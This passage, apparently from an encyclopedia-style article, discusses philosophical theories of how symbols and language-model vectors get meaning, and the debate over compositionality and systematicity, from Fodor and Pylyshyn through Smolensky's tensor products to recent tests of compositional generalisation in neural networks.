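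Philosophers have proposed several further conditions to allow for representations that are wrong. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers sorts such theories by whether they rely on what causes a representation or on how the system uses it.

#### Fodor: the causes that other causes depend on

Fodor thought that CAT means *cat* because of its causal relations to cats. Foxes also cause the robot to store CAT, but only because cats do and foxes look like cats. If cats stopped causing CAT, foxes would stop too. But if the robot learned to tell foxes from cats, cats would still cause CAT. The fox connection therefore depends on the cat connection and not the other way round, and for Fodor this asymmetry is what makes it a mistake to store CAT in response to a fox.

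This answer makes meaning independent of anyone who reads the symbol. But it's hard to explain why one connection depends on the other without saying that the robot uses CAT for cats, which is what Fodor wants to explain. The test can also pick out the wrong thing. Cats cause CAT only by producing certain patterns in the camera, so the cat connection depends on the pattern connection, and CAT might seem to mean the pattern. Fodor could reply that no particular pattern is necessary, since a cat's miaow could also cause CAT, but the simple robot has only its camera. Numbers are still a problem because they don't cause anything.

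#### Millikan: what a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped hearts survive through evolution. The philosopher Ruth Millikan used this notion of function to explain representation, and Fred Dretske developed a related theory in which learning can also provide functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of enabling the system to respond to. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic*.

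A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake. The state that triggered its tongue exists because it helped earlier frogs catch food, and pellets aren't food. But the state could still mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, since all three usually occurred together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal to look for the property that explains why snapping survived. Frogs benefited because flies were nutritious, not because they were dark. This rules out *small dark moving thing*, but it doesn't clearly settle whether the state means *fly* or *food*.

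The theory's main drawback is that it makes meaning depend on history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would talk and behave just like the original, but its brain states would have no history and so, on the classical version of the theory, would represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. The objection is weaker if the theory is about how representations actually arise, since no Swampman has ever existed.

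*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises another doubt. It holds that teleosemantics explains why a state has one content rather than another, but assumes that the state has content at all. Someone who thinks that meaning is a certain kind of function won't accept that these are separate questions.

#### Cummins and Egan: a mapping that explains success

The machine that added two and three by moving strokes around had no causal contact with numbers, and evolution played no part in it. In 1989 the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an account that fits this case well. If we map each row of strokes to a number, the machine's physical steps from one tape to the next match the steps of addition. This match explains why the machine can be used to add. According to Cummins, the strokes represent numbers because they have this role in the explanation.

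The difficulty is that mappings are easy to find. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. This match would not help the frog catch flies. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to those internal relations, and that its success depend on how well they match the outside ones.

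Error then depends on what counts as success. If we choose the mapping to fit whatever a machine does, even Smith's machine that returned −27 made no mistake. Cummins later distinguished what a representation depicts from what the system uses it for. A map of Chicago can be accurate, but a visitor who uses it in Paris will get lost. This account of error is sensible, but something must still determine what the system uses the map for, and the obvious candidates are the system's function and its users' intentions.

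*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a neural network that receives pairs of pictures. One of the network's internal states stands for "the second two are the same", but the network sometimes enters this state when those two pictures differ, and then gives a wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the state misrepresented the pictures and that this helps explain the wrong answer. However, the state gets its content partly from "our assumptions about the contents of the inputs and outputs", so the explanation relies on meanings we have already assumed.

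The philosopher Frances Egan accepts this reliance. On her deflationary view, a computational theory of vision specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. Saying that the mechanism represents the edges of objects adds a gloss, which helps people see how the computation contributes to sight. If the same patterns of light came from something other than edges, the mechanism would compute the same function, but people would need a different gloss. Egan's view makes very few assumptions and fits how researchers often talk. The drawback is that the robot is mistaken about the fox only relative to a gloss that someone has a use for. Like Smith's attributed designation, the view can't explain where meaning comes from.

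### Horst on symbols and conventions

All these theories assume that a system contains symbols and ask how those symbols get their meanings. The philosopher Steven Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, thinks there is already a problem with the word "symbol". He distinguishes between markers, signifiers and counters, which are roughly symbols considered as members of a type, as bearers of meaning and as pieces in a system of rules. He argues that even markers are conventional, because a shape alone doesn't determine which letter it is. For example, the shape P is a *p* to someone reading English and a *rho*, which sounds like an *r*, to someone reading Greek.

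If symbols in this ordinary sense depend on conventions, they can't explain how thoughts get their meanings, because conventions depend on people who already have thoughts. A supporter of the computational theory can answer that symbols in the brain don't depend on convention. Horst replies that "symbol" and "meaning" then have new senses, and that the theory still has to explain how meaning in the new sense could give rise to the meanings of thoughts.

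The circuit that sorts voltages into 0s and 1s seems to be a counterexample to the first half of this argument, as it was to Kuczynski's claim about types. But the second half still applies to Rosenbloom and to Newell and Simon. If "symbol" means only something that a machine can sort and use, we can't assume that symbols in this sense have meanings just because words do. In his 2011 preface, Horst wrote that he still stood by his criticisms. He had never thought that they undermined empirical research in cognitive science, only the philosophical claim that symbols explain the meanings of mental states.

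### Whether the vectors in language models refer

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, raise the same questions again. Developers first train them to predict the next *token*, here meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The networks compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than the arbitrary tokens of Harnad's definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term *vector grounding problem* for the question of how such vectors could be about anything outside language.

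Reference is easy to achieve on Newell's definition. A language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital, people wrote about it, and developers trained the model on that writing. The model's behaviour depends on Warsaw, so presumably something in the model designates Warsaw. Almost everyone in the debate thinks reference requires more than this.

A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) suggests why. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers. It has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo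 and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the islanders may never notice the switch. The question is whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even if nobody noticed.

#### The argument from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things people call grounding: connections from a word to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, and to a store of information. They think only the first, *referential* grounding, solves the grounding problem. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it, both from teleosemantics. The system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

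For the first condition, they rely on the people who wrote the text. The connection is indirect, as it is when people learn about quarks or ancient cities from others. For the second, they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the model. If the raters prefer accurate answers, this training preserves internal states that help produce true answers because those states carry information about the world.

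They argue more cautiously that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For instance, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next move.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a post about the final version of their paper, they explain that connecting a language model to a robot doesn't give the model a new ability to refer to things merely because another part of the robot moves.

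#### Objections to the argument from training

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that two identical models could differ in whether they refer. Suppose a model is so good that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The fine-tuned copy would have the history that teleosemantics requires and the original wouldn't, even though their weights are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, since developers copy and back up models all the time. This version of the Swampman case could really happen, so supporters of teleosemantics can't dismiss it as imaginary, though they may accept the result, as some do for Swampman.

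Another objection is that training selects for the wrong thing. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it for a while. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer, but it would still be the best prediction of what people write, so training on text would reward it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that fine-tuning doesn't solve this because it directs the model's representations towards human *beliefs*. Raters who hadn't heard the news would reward "Warsaw" too. A frog's stomach differs from these raters because it gets no food from a pellet, however much the pellet looks like a fly.

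In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Florin Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics is convincing for frogs because evolution selected them for feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu adds that developers select language models for producing suitable language, so the models' connection to the world comes secondhand from the people who rate their output.

These objections are strongest when raters reward whatever sounds right. They are weaker if raters check the answers and prefer "Warsaw" because it is the capital of Poland, since that fact then helps explain why the model kept that answer. They are weaker still for some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models trained on images, language and robot movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed, and success in an action such as grasping a cup doesn't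 depend on a rater's judgment.

#### Mappings and inherited reference

Williams takes the mapping-based approach. Researchers have found that the vectors for colour words in some models are arranged a little like the colours themselves. The vectors' arrangement might only reflect how people use colour words, which also mirrors the relations between colours. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant similarly holds that models as a whole directly represent a class of appropriate texts, not the world.

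Better evidence comes from intervening in a model. In one experiment that Williams describes, researchers found a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to name China tended to produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So at least some models use the relation between a country's vector and its capital's. Williams argues that whether they use it to get facts right or only to predict text depends on which of these their training rewarded. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against assuming that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. The warning is fair, but it doesn't settle what any particular vector represents.

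Other philosophers think a model's words get their reference from the people who used them before, as Kripke's theory suggests. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, attributes versions of this view to Mandelkern and Linzen and to Koch. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they got the name from earlier speakers, and a model gets it from its training text. This is a persuasive account of a model's *output*, but the name in a printed book refers to Napoleon for the same reason, and nobody thinks the printing press has representations of him. Rhee similarly objects that a chain of earlier uses doesn't explain how the reference guides what the model does. He thinks reference involves a profile of abilities, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and that models may have a derivative form of reference.

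*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded.

One can also deny that meaning needs reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view of Piantadosi and Hill that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. This works well for "prime number" and "justice", which nobody learns by pointing, and it would let a model learn much of what such words mean from text. The natural objection is Harnad's dictionary, which contains many relations between words but doesn't let the learner find out what they refer to. A defender could reply that the learner might still learn a good deal about how the words are related, and that this is part of their meaning. That may be right, but it doesn't explain what the symbols refer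 to.

If the vectors do refer, they may refer to things people don't expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could give its internal states contents that match no human concept. For example, researchers may label a vector "Warsaw" because it is active whenever the city comes up, but the vector might track some other feature that was useful in training and that no language has a word for.

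## Whether the meaning of an expression must be built from its parts

Even a complete theory of what CAT stands for would leave most of language unexplained, because people mostly use words in sentences. People understand "the cat hid the bishop's telephone" the first time they read it, so they can't have learned its meaning as a unit. Presumably they work it out from the words and their arrangement.

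*Composability*, one of Rosenbloom's optional properties, is easy to confuse with *compositionality*. Composability means only that symbols can be joined. Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Symbols can be composable without the meanings of their combinations being compositional. For example, a cloakroom attendant can join letters and digits to make the tickets A7, A8 and B7. Each ticket stands for a coat, but the letter A doesn't stand for anything, and coats A7 and A8 needn't have anything in common.

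Writers on symbol systems often call both syntax and semantics "compositional", although syntax concerns how symbols join and semantics concerns what the results mean. For example, Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) write of a "compositional syntax and semantics" in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*.

### The principle and its exceptions

Let *m* be a semantic mapping, which gives each expression its meaning, and let *F* be a way of joining two expressions, *a* and *b*. The principle says that there is a fixed function *G* for which:

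> m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

There can be a different *G* for each way of joining expressions, but each *G* takes only the meanings of *a* and *b* as input.

The Lisp expression `(+ 2 3)` satisfies the principle. *F* puts a plus sign in front of two expressions, and *G* is addition. We can test the principle by replacing a part with another expression that has the same meaning. The meaning of the whole should stay the same. `(+ 1 2)` stands for three, so we can replace `3` with it, and the result, `(+ 2 (+ 1 2))`, still stands for five.

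Quotation fails this test. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but when each is put in quotation marks, the first names an eight-letter word and the second a ten-letter word. The same happens in Lisp. On Smith's account, `5` and `(+ 2 3)` both designate the number five, but `'5` designates a numeral and `'(+ 2 3)` designates a list, so what a quoted expression designates cannot be a function of what the expression inside it designates.

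The rule that quotation marks around any expression name that expression is easy to learn, and it explains why a person who understands one quotation understands them all. Treating each quoted expression as a simple name with no meaningful parts would leave this unexplained. But under this rule *G* depends on the expression itself as well as its meaning, so the principle no longer holds as stated.

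The meaning of an idiom isn't built from the meanings of its words either. "The man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, but "the man kicked the pail" can't. People usually deal with this by treating the idiom as one long word.

Programs that change the machine's state as they run look like another exception. Suppose the variable A has the value 1, and S is an expression that sets A to 2 and then returns 2. Lisp evaluates from left to right, so `(+ S A)` gives 4, because A has already changed when Lisp reaches it. If we replace S with the numeral 2, which stands for the same number, the sum is 3. We can keep the principle by defining an expression's meaning as a function from the machine's state to a value and a new state. S and 2 then have different meanings, because only S changes the state. Smith complained that this approach makes even the numeral 5 stand for something much more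 complicated than five.

Repairs like this are nearly always available, which makes the bare principle weaker than it looks. In a language without synonyms, the replacement test can never fail. "John loves Mary" could mean that it is raining, "Mary loves John" could mean that seven is prime, and *G* could be a list of such pairings. Nobody could use such a list to understand a new sentence, so to explain how people do this, *G* has to be a rule that they can learn from some cases and apply to others.

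Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, therefore use a stronger version, in which a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every expression that contains it. Their model case is "brown cow", which is true of a thing exactly when the thing is brown and is a cow. They think many apparent exceptions aren't real. For example, a good book is good to read and a good fight is fun to watch, but in both phrases "good" means roughly that the thing answers to our interest in things of its kind. This is why we can partly understand "a good flurg" without knowing what a flurg is.

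They quote a connectionist critic who suggests that "coffee" has a different representation in "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee". They reply with the inference that, since turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, the conclusion wouldn't follow, and they say that nobody has explained what kind of similarity between the meanings would be enough. This is persuasive for "slower than", but it doesn't show that every word is equally constant, and they admit that it is uncertain how compositional natural languages are.

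### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used compositionality to argue against *connectionism*, which models the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit each other through weighted connections. The network learns by adjusting the weights. They contrasted connectionist models with what they called Classical models, including Newell's. In a Classical model, a complex representation gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement, and the processes that operate on it depend on this structure.

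They illustrate the difference with two small machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape and a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. This rule gets A from A&B and C from C&D. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so activity in the first causes activity in the second. Unlike its label, the "A&B" node has no parts, and the machine would run the same way with other labels or none. To get C from "C and D", it needs two more nodes and another connection.

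Their first argument is from *productivity*. People seem able, in principle, to understand indefinitely many sentences, but they have finite brains. The obvious explanation is that they build the sentences from a finite stock of parts by rules they can apply repeatedly. Connectionists objected that people can't follow even "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this shows only a shortage of memory or attention, since people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which keeps adding clauses to a single sentence. But they rested their case on *systematicity* instead, because opponents might still deny that human abilities are unbounded.

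Systematicity is the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. Their example was "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John"; later writers often use "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never know their language like that. The argument then runs as follows:

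1. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. To have a thought is to have a mental representation with that content.
3. If the two representations had no parts in common, there would be no reason why someone who could form one could form the other, any more than understanding "rabbit" brings with it an understanding of "tree".
4. So the two representations contain the same parts in different arrangements.
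5. These thoughts are also related in meaning, so the parts must contribute much the same meaning to both.
6. The mind therefore has structured symbols with a compositional semantics, which makes it Classical.

Reasoning also seems systematic. It would be very odd if someone could infer that John went to the shop when told that he and one or three other people went, but not when told that he and two others went. In a network of unstructured nodes, this pattern would be as likely as any other.

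Together these arguments pose a dilemma for neural networks as theories of thought. A network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, while a network with them is only an *implementation* of a Classical system, so it describes the hardware on which the symbols run and isn't a rival theory. McLaughlin (2009) defended the same challenge two decades later in *Systematicity redux*.

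Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it isn't enough for a connectionist to choose to build only systematic networks, with a node for "Mary loves John" wherever there is one for "John loves Mary". The connectionist must also say what mechanism in nature produces only systematic minds.

Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, reports that several doubted whether animals' thoughts are systematic in this way, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that an animal that can pick out a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square. Gomila and colleagues trace systematicity to language and deny that it is a general feature of thought. Their view would limit the argument but not defeat it, because a theory of mind still has to explain the thoughts people express in language.

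The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised the more damaging objection that Classical models don't explain systematicity either without further assumptions. A Classical grammar could allow "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. A mind with that grammar would have structured symbols and could represent John's loving Mary, but not Mary's loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. This suggests that human grammars aren't like that, but the definition of a Classical system doesn't guarantee it. So the argument from systematicity seems to show that systematic minds need some way of reusing parts, but not that structured symbols are enough.

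### Two ways of combining parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for a way out of the dilemma by asking what it takes for a representation to have parts. In *concatenative* compositionality, as Martínez-Manrique explains it, an expression contains tokens of its parts, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary". In *functional* compositionality, general and reliable processes can build the expression from its parts and recover the parts from it, but the expression needn't contain them.

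A numerical code is a simple example of the functional kind. Suppose John's code is 1 and Mary's is 3. The code for who loves whom is 2 raised to the power of the lover's code, multiplied by 3 raised to the power of the beloved's code. "John loves Mary" becomes 2 × 27 = 54, and "Mary loves John" becomes 8 × 3 = 24. The numeral 54 contains neither a 1 nor a 3, but we can recover both codes by counting how many times 54 divides by 2 (once) and by 3 (three times). The method works for any pair of people.

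Strictly speaking, van Gelder's distinction is between two kinds of composability, since it concerns how to build a representation and take it apart. Compositional meaning requires a further step, but an easy one. If we can recover the lover and the beloved from the code, we can use a fixed rule to work out what the code means. Van Gelder thought that networks with functional compositionality could explain systematicity without being Classical.

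### Working through a tensor product

Smolensky developed the best-known method of this kind, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and presented it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). A network represents things by patterns of activity across its units, and we can write each pattern as a vector. Suppose that (1, 0) represents John and (0, 1) represents Mary.

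Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because the order of addition doesn't matter. The sum records who is involved but not who loves whom. Eliasmith and Bechtel call a compositional meaning an "additive function" of the meanings of its parts. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because addition can't distinguish these sentences.

Smolensky solves this by giving each *role* in the sentence a vector too. For example, the agent, who does the loving, could be (0.6, 0.8), and the patient, who is loved, could be (0.8, −0.6). John and Mary are *fillers*, which can occupy either role. Smolensky binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result, called a tensor product, is a grid of four numbers. Adding the grids gives the representation of the sentence.

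| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| **"John loves Mary"** (sum of the two above) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Mary as agent | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| John as patient | 0.8, −0.6 | 0, 0 |
| **"Mary loves John"** (sum of the two above) | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The sentences now have different grids. (The verb is missing because it is the same in both. To include it, we would need a third role and longer role vectors.)

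To find out who the agent is, multiply the grid by the agent's vector, one row at a time. For "John loves Mary":

- The top row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.
- The bottom row gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

The answer is (1, 0), the vector for John. The same calculation on "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. Multiplying by the patient's vector recovers the patient instead.

This works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by one removes the other's filler. Smolensky proved that when roles are not at right angles, the result includes some of the wrong filler. If the patient's vector were (1, 0), multiplying by the agent's vector to find the agent of "John loves Mary" would give (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with some Mary. A different multiplier avoids this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In this case, multiplying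 by (0, 1.25) instead of the agent's own vector gives exactly John.

With two-number role vectors, only two roles can be separated perfectly. In general, perfect separation requires at least as many numbers in each vector as there are roles. Adding several sentences together can also lose information. The grids for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" add up to a grid whose rows are both 1.4, 0.2, and the grids for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" give the same total. Smolensky describes this kind of confusion for pairs of letters and shows that more specific roles can prevent it. Here, "lover of Mary" and "lover of John" could be two separate roles.

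A network can do all this with a grid of *binding units*. Each binding unit multiplies the activity of one filler unit by that of one role unit and adds the product to its existing activity. If such a network can represent "John loves Mary", it can also represent "Mary loves John", because both sentences use the same fillers, roles and binding operation.

Smolensky wanted the network to process the whole grid at once, in the usual connectionist way, while the grid could still be usefully described in terms of symbols. He thought a network that merely imitated a Classical machine would be just as brittle as other symbolic programs.

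### Whether absent parts can be causes

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in their reply to Smolensky, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), that he hadn't escaped the dilemma. They count one expression as a Classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*). Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "Mary". But the grid for this sentence contains 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, and Mary's vector, (0, 1), isn't one of its rows or columns.

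John arguably has a row to himself that shows his role, but only because the fillers are so simple. He has no such row if the fillers are mixed as well. If John is (0.6, 0.8), Mary is (0.8, −0.6) and the roles stay the same, the grid for "Mary loves John" has 0.96, 0.28 in the top row and 0.28, −0.96 in the bottom row. No part of it looks like the vector for John, Mary, agent or patient, but multiplying the grid by the agent's vector still gives (0.8, −0.6), the vector for Mary.

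Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection is that the parts of a representation can't affect what the network does next, because a process can respond only to what is physically there, and the parts aren't. The network therefore can't be sensitive to the structure of its representations. In their view, the grid at most *represents* a structure without having it, as a description of a bridge does.

Aydede thinks that Fodor and McLaughlin assert this more than argue for it. Their case seems to rest on asking how else a process could respond to structure, and the multiplication above is at least a possible answer, since it returns the agent whichever fillers we choose. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the network has to extract Mary's vector before anything else can respond to it, and that the vector is then present in the ordinary way.

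In an experiment relevant to this reply, Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into vectors and a second to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for the matching passive one. The second network did this in a single step, without extracting the words. Aydede accepts that such work has serious technical difficulties and concludes that nobody yet knows whether processes can be fully sensitive to structure that isn't explicitly present.

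There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that presence matters so much. Suppose again that John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), and that the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). The grid for "John loves Mary" then has John's vector in its first column and Mary's in its second, so it is a pair of slots with both fillers present, as Fodor and McLaughlin require. Smolensky points out that, with a few qualifications, a network that uses slots and one that uses blended vectors behave in exactly corresponding ways if every unit only adds up its weighted inputs. It would be strange if John could be a cause in the first network but not in the second. However, the correspondence fails when the units do anything more complicated than adding, as they do in most useful networks, and damage to a single unit has different effects in the two cases.

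Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that one can split a vector into a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so nothing makes John and Mary *the* parts of the grid. Guarini (1996) answers in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that the same is true of written sentences. One could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a Classical machine avoids this only because somebody built it to divide sentences at the spaces. Similarly, a tensor product network is wired to divide its grids by role.

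Their last objection is the hardest to answer. They grant that Smolensky can wire a network that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but object that he could equally well have wired one that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that this is true of connectionist networks in general but not of tensor product networks, which have to be systematic once they have a set of fillers and a set of roles. That seems right, but only because the designer decided that every filler can go with every role. The Classical theorist makes the same kind of decision when writing a grammar in which "John" and "Mary" can each be subject or object, so if this counts against Smolensky's explanation, it also counts against the Classical one.

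The dispute over whether tensor products are an alternative to Classical symbols is partly about definitions. Guarini says they are, because operations on the grids don't match step by step with operations on sentences that contain their parts. Aydede says they aren't, because he reads the language of thought hypothesis as requiring only structured representations and processes that respond to the structure, however a system physically achieves this. On his reading, if tensor product networks succeed, they have a language of thought, though of a new and interesting kind. This reading fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's two defining conditions better, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so supporters of the hypothesis can't then use it to rule out neural networks.

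Martínez-Manrique finds the connectionist replies less convincing. He says that none has won general agreement, even among connectionists. He also thinks that the models' explanations depend on the elements *John*, *loves* and *Mary*, and that the vectors and learning rules add only details of implementation.

### An explanation from category theory

In 2010, the cognitive scientists Steven Phillips and William Wilson tried to explain systematicity without an extra assumption about which parts go where. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. In *Five aspects of compositionality and a universal principle*, Phillips bases the explanation on "universal morphisms", which he describes as the optimal way to factor cognition into components.

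Ordered pairs give a simple example of a universal property. The set of all ordered pairs of people has two maps back to the set of people, one taking each pair to its first member and the other to its second. Suppose another set, such as a set of scenes, also has two maps to people, one giving the lover in each scene and the other the beloved. Then exactly one map from scenes to pairs agrees with both. It sends the scene in which John loves Mary to (John, Mary) and the scene in which Mary loves John to (Mary, John). If the set of pairs lacked (Mary, John), no pair would match the second scene, and the set wouldn't have this universal property.

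So a mind that represents relations with a structure of this kind can't have the gap that Aizawa's objection allows. This improves on saying only that thoughts have parts, since a grammar that restricts "John" to one position also gives thoughts parts. But it doesn't explain why human minds have the universal structure rather than a smaller one that works for the scenes they meet. Evolution or learning might favour the universal structure because it is simpler, but then part of the explanation comes from evolution or learning rather than from the mathematics.

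### Testing neural networks on new combinations

While philosophers argued about what networks could do in principle, computer scientists began testing them on *compositional generalisation*. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines this as the ability to recombine known elements or rules to understand or produce new combinations. Researchers measure it by training a network on some combinations and testing it on others.

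In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an influential test called SCAN. It contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent neural networks, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands in several ways:

| Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
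| A random 80 per cent of the commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 per cent |
| "Turn left" on its own, and other commands without it | Longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3 per cent |
| "Jump" on its own, and every command without it | Longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2 per cent |

The last result is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. The networks could carry out "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", but almost never "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because other training commands, such as "walk left", also included the action of turning left. So the networks had learned how particular actions fit into sequences, but not a general rule for "twice".

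Lake and Baroni tried a different way of training in 2023. They first gave 25 people a miniature language of made-up words that stood for coloured circles and for operations on them. "Dax" meant a red circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. After studying 14 examples, the participants had to work out what new combinations, such as "zup fep", meant. About 81 per cent of their answers followed the rules of the language.

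The network was a transformer, the type used in language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of small languages that gave the same words different meanings. It couldn't succeed by memorising what "dax" meant, so it had to learn to pick up new words from a few examples and combine them. When they tested it on the language the people had learned, about 82 per cent of its answers followed the rules. The closeness of the two scores is a little less surprising because they had deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training. They also trained networks in this way on SCAN, where the error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1 per cent.

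These results refute the claim that an ordinary neural network can't behave systematically. They also suggest an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism, since training on constantly changing languages rewards general rules and penalises gaps. But the network was systematic only in the ways it had been trained to be. It failed completely on the SCAN test with longer action sequences, and on sentence structures more complex than those in training. A person who understands "the cat on the mat" can usually understand "the cat on the mat in the hall" without special practice.

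Large language models train on far more text, so it is harder to tell whether a combination is new to them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports an earlier finding that even the leading models of the time couldn't generalise compositionally. It suggests that previous remedies fell short because most trained the model to predict one token at a time, which doesn't directly reward getting the whole answer right, whereas reinforcement learning can.

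Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that language models can now solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They studied this ability, which is broader than understanding new sentences, by changing the *harness*, the software that controls what text a model receives and what it can do. In the simplest harness, the model receives everything that has happened so far, so longer tasks produce longer, less familiar inputs. In their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, the long text stays outside the model's input. The model writes a program that divides up the text, sends the pieces to fresh copies of a language model, and combines the answers.

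They used reinforcement learning to train the same model on short tasks, with several harnesses and without one, and then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two hidden items to find, and the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens with eight. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but did poorly on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its score on the long tasks rose along with its score on the short ones.

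Calling other copies of the model mattered most when each piece of text needed some judgment. For tasks that ordinary code can solve, such as following links in a graph, a harness that only let the model write code also generalised well. But code can't classify thousands of questions by topic, though it can divide them up. On one such task, Zhang and colleagues found that the copies were about as accurate on pieces of long texts as on pieces of short ones.

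The training also carried over between subjects. A model that learned to find essay questions calling for a similar style of writing became better at finding similar mathematics problems. The wording was quite different, but the same program structure worked for both.

In these experiments, the program plays the role of *G* in the formula for compositionality. It combines the answers for the parts by a rule that stays the same whatever the parts contain, and it is itself an explicit expression with parts. A supporter of Classical symbols could fairly point out that the system generalised best when some of its structure was in ordinary code. But a neural network wrote that code, often for a longer text or a different subject than any in its training, so the Classical theorist still has to explain how the network could do that.

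## Whether symbols need quantities attached to them

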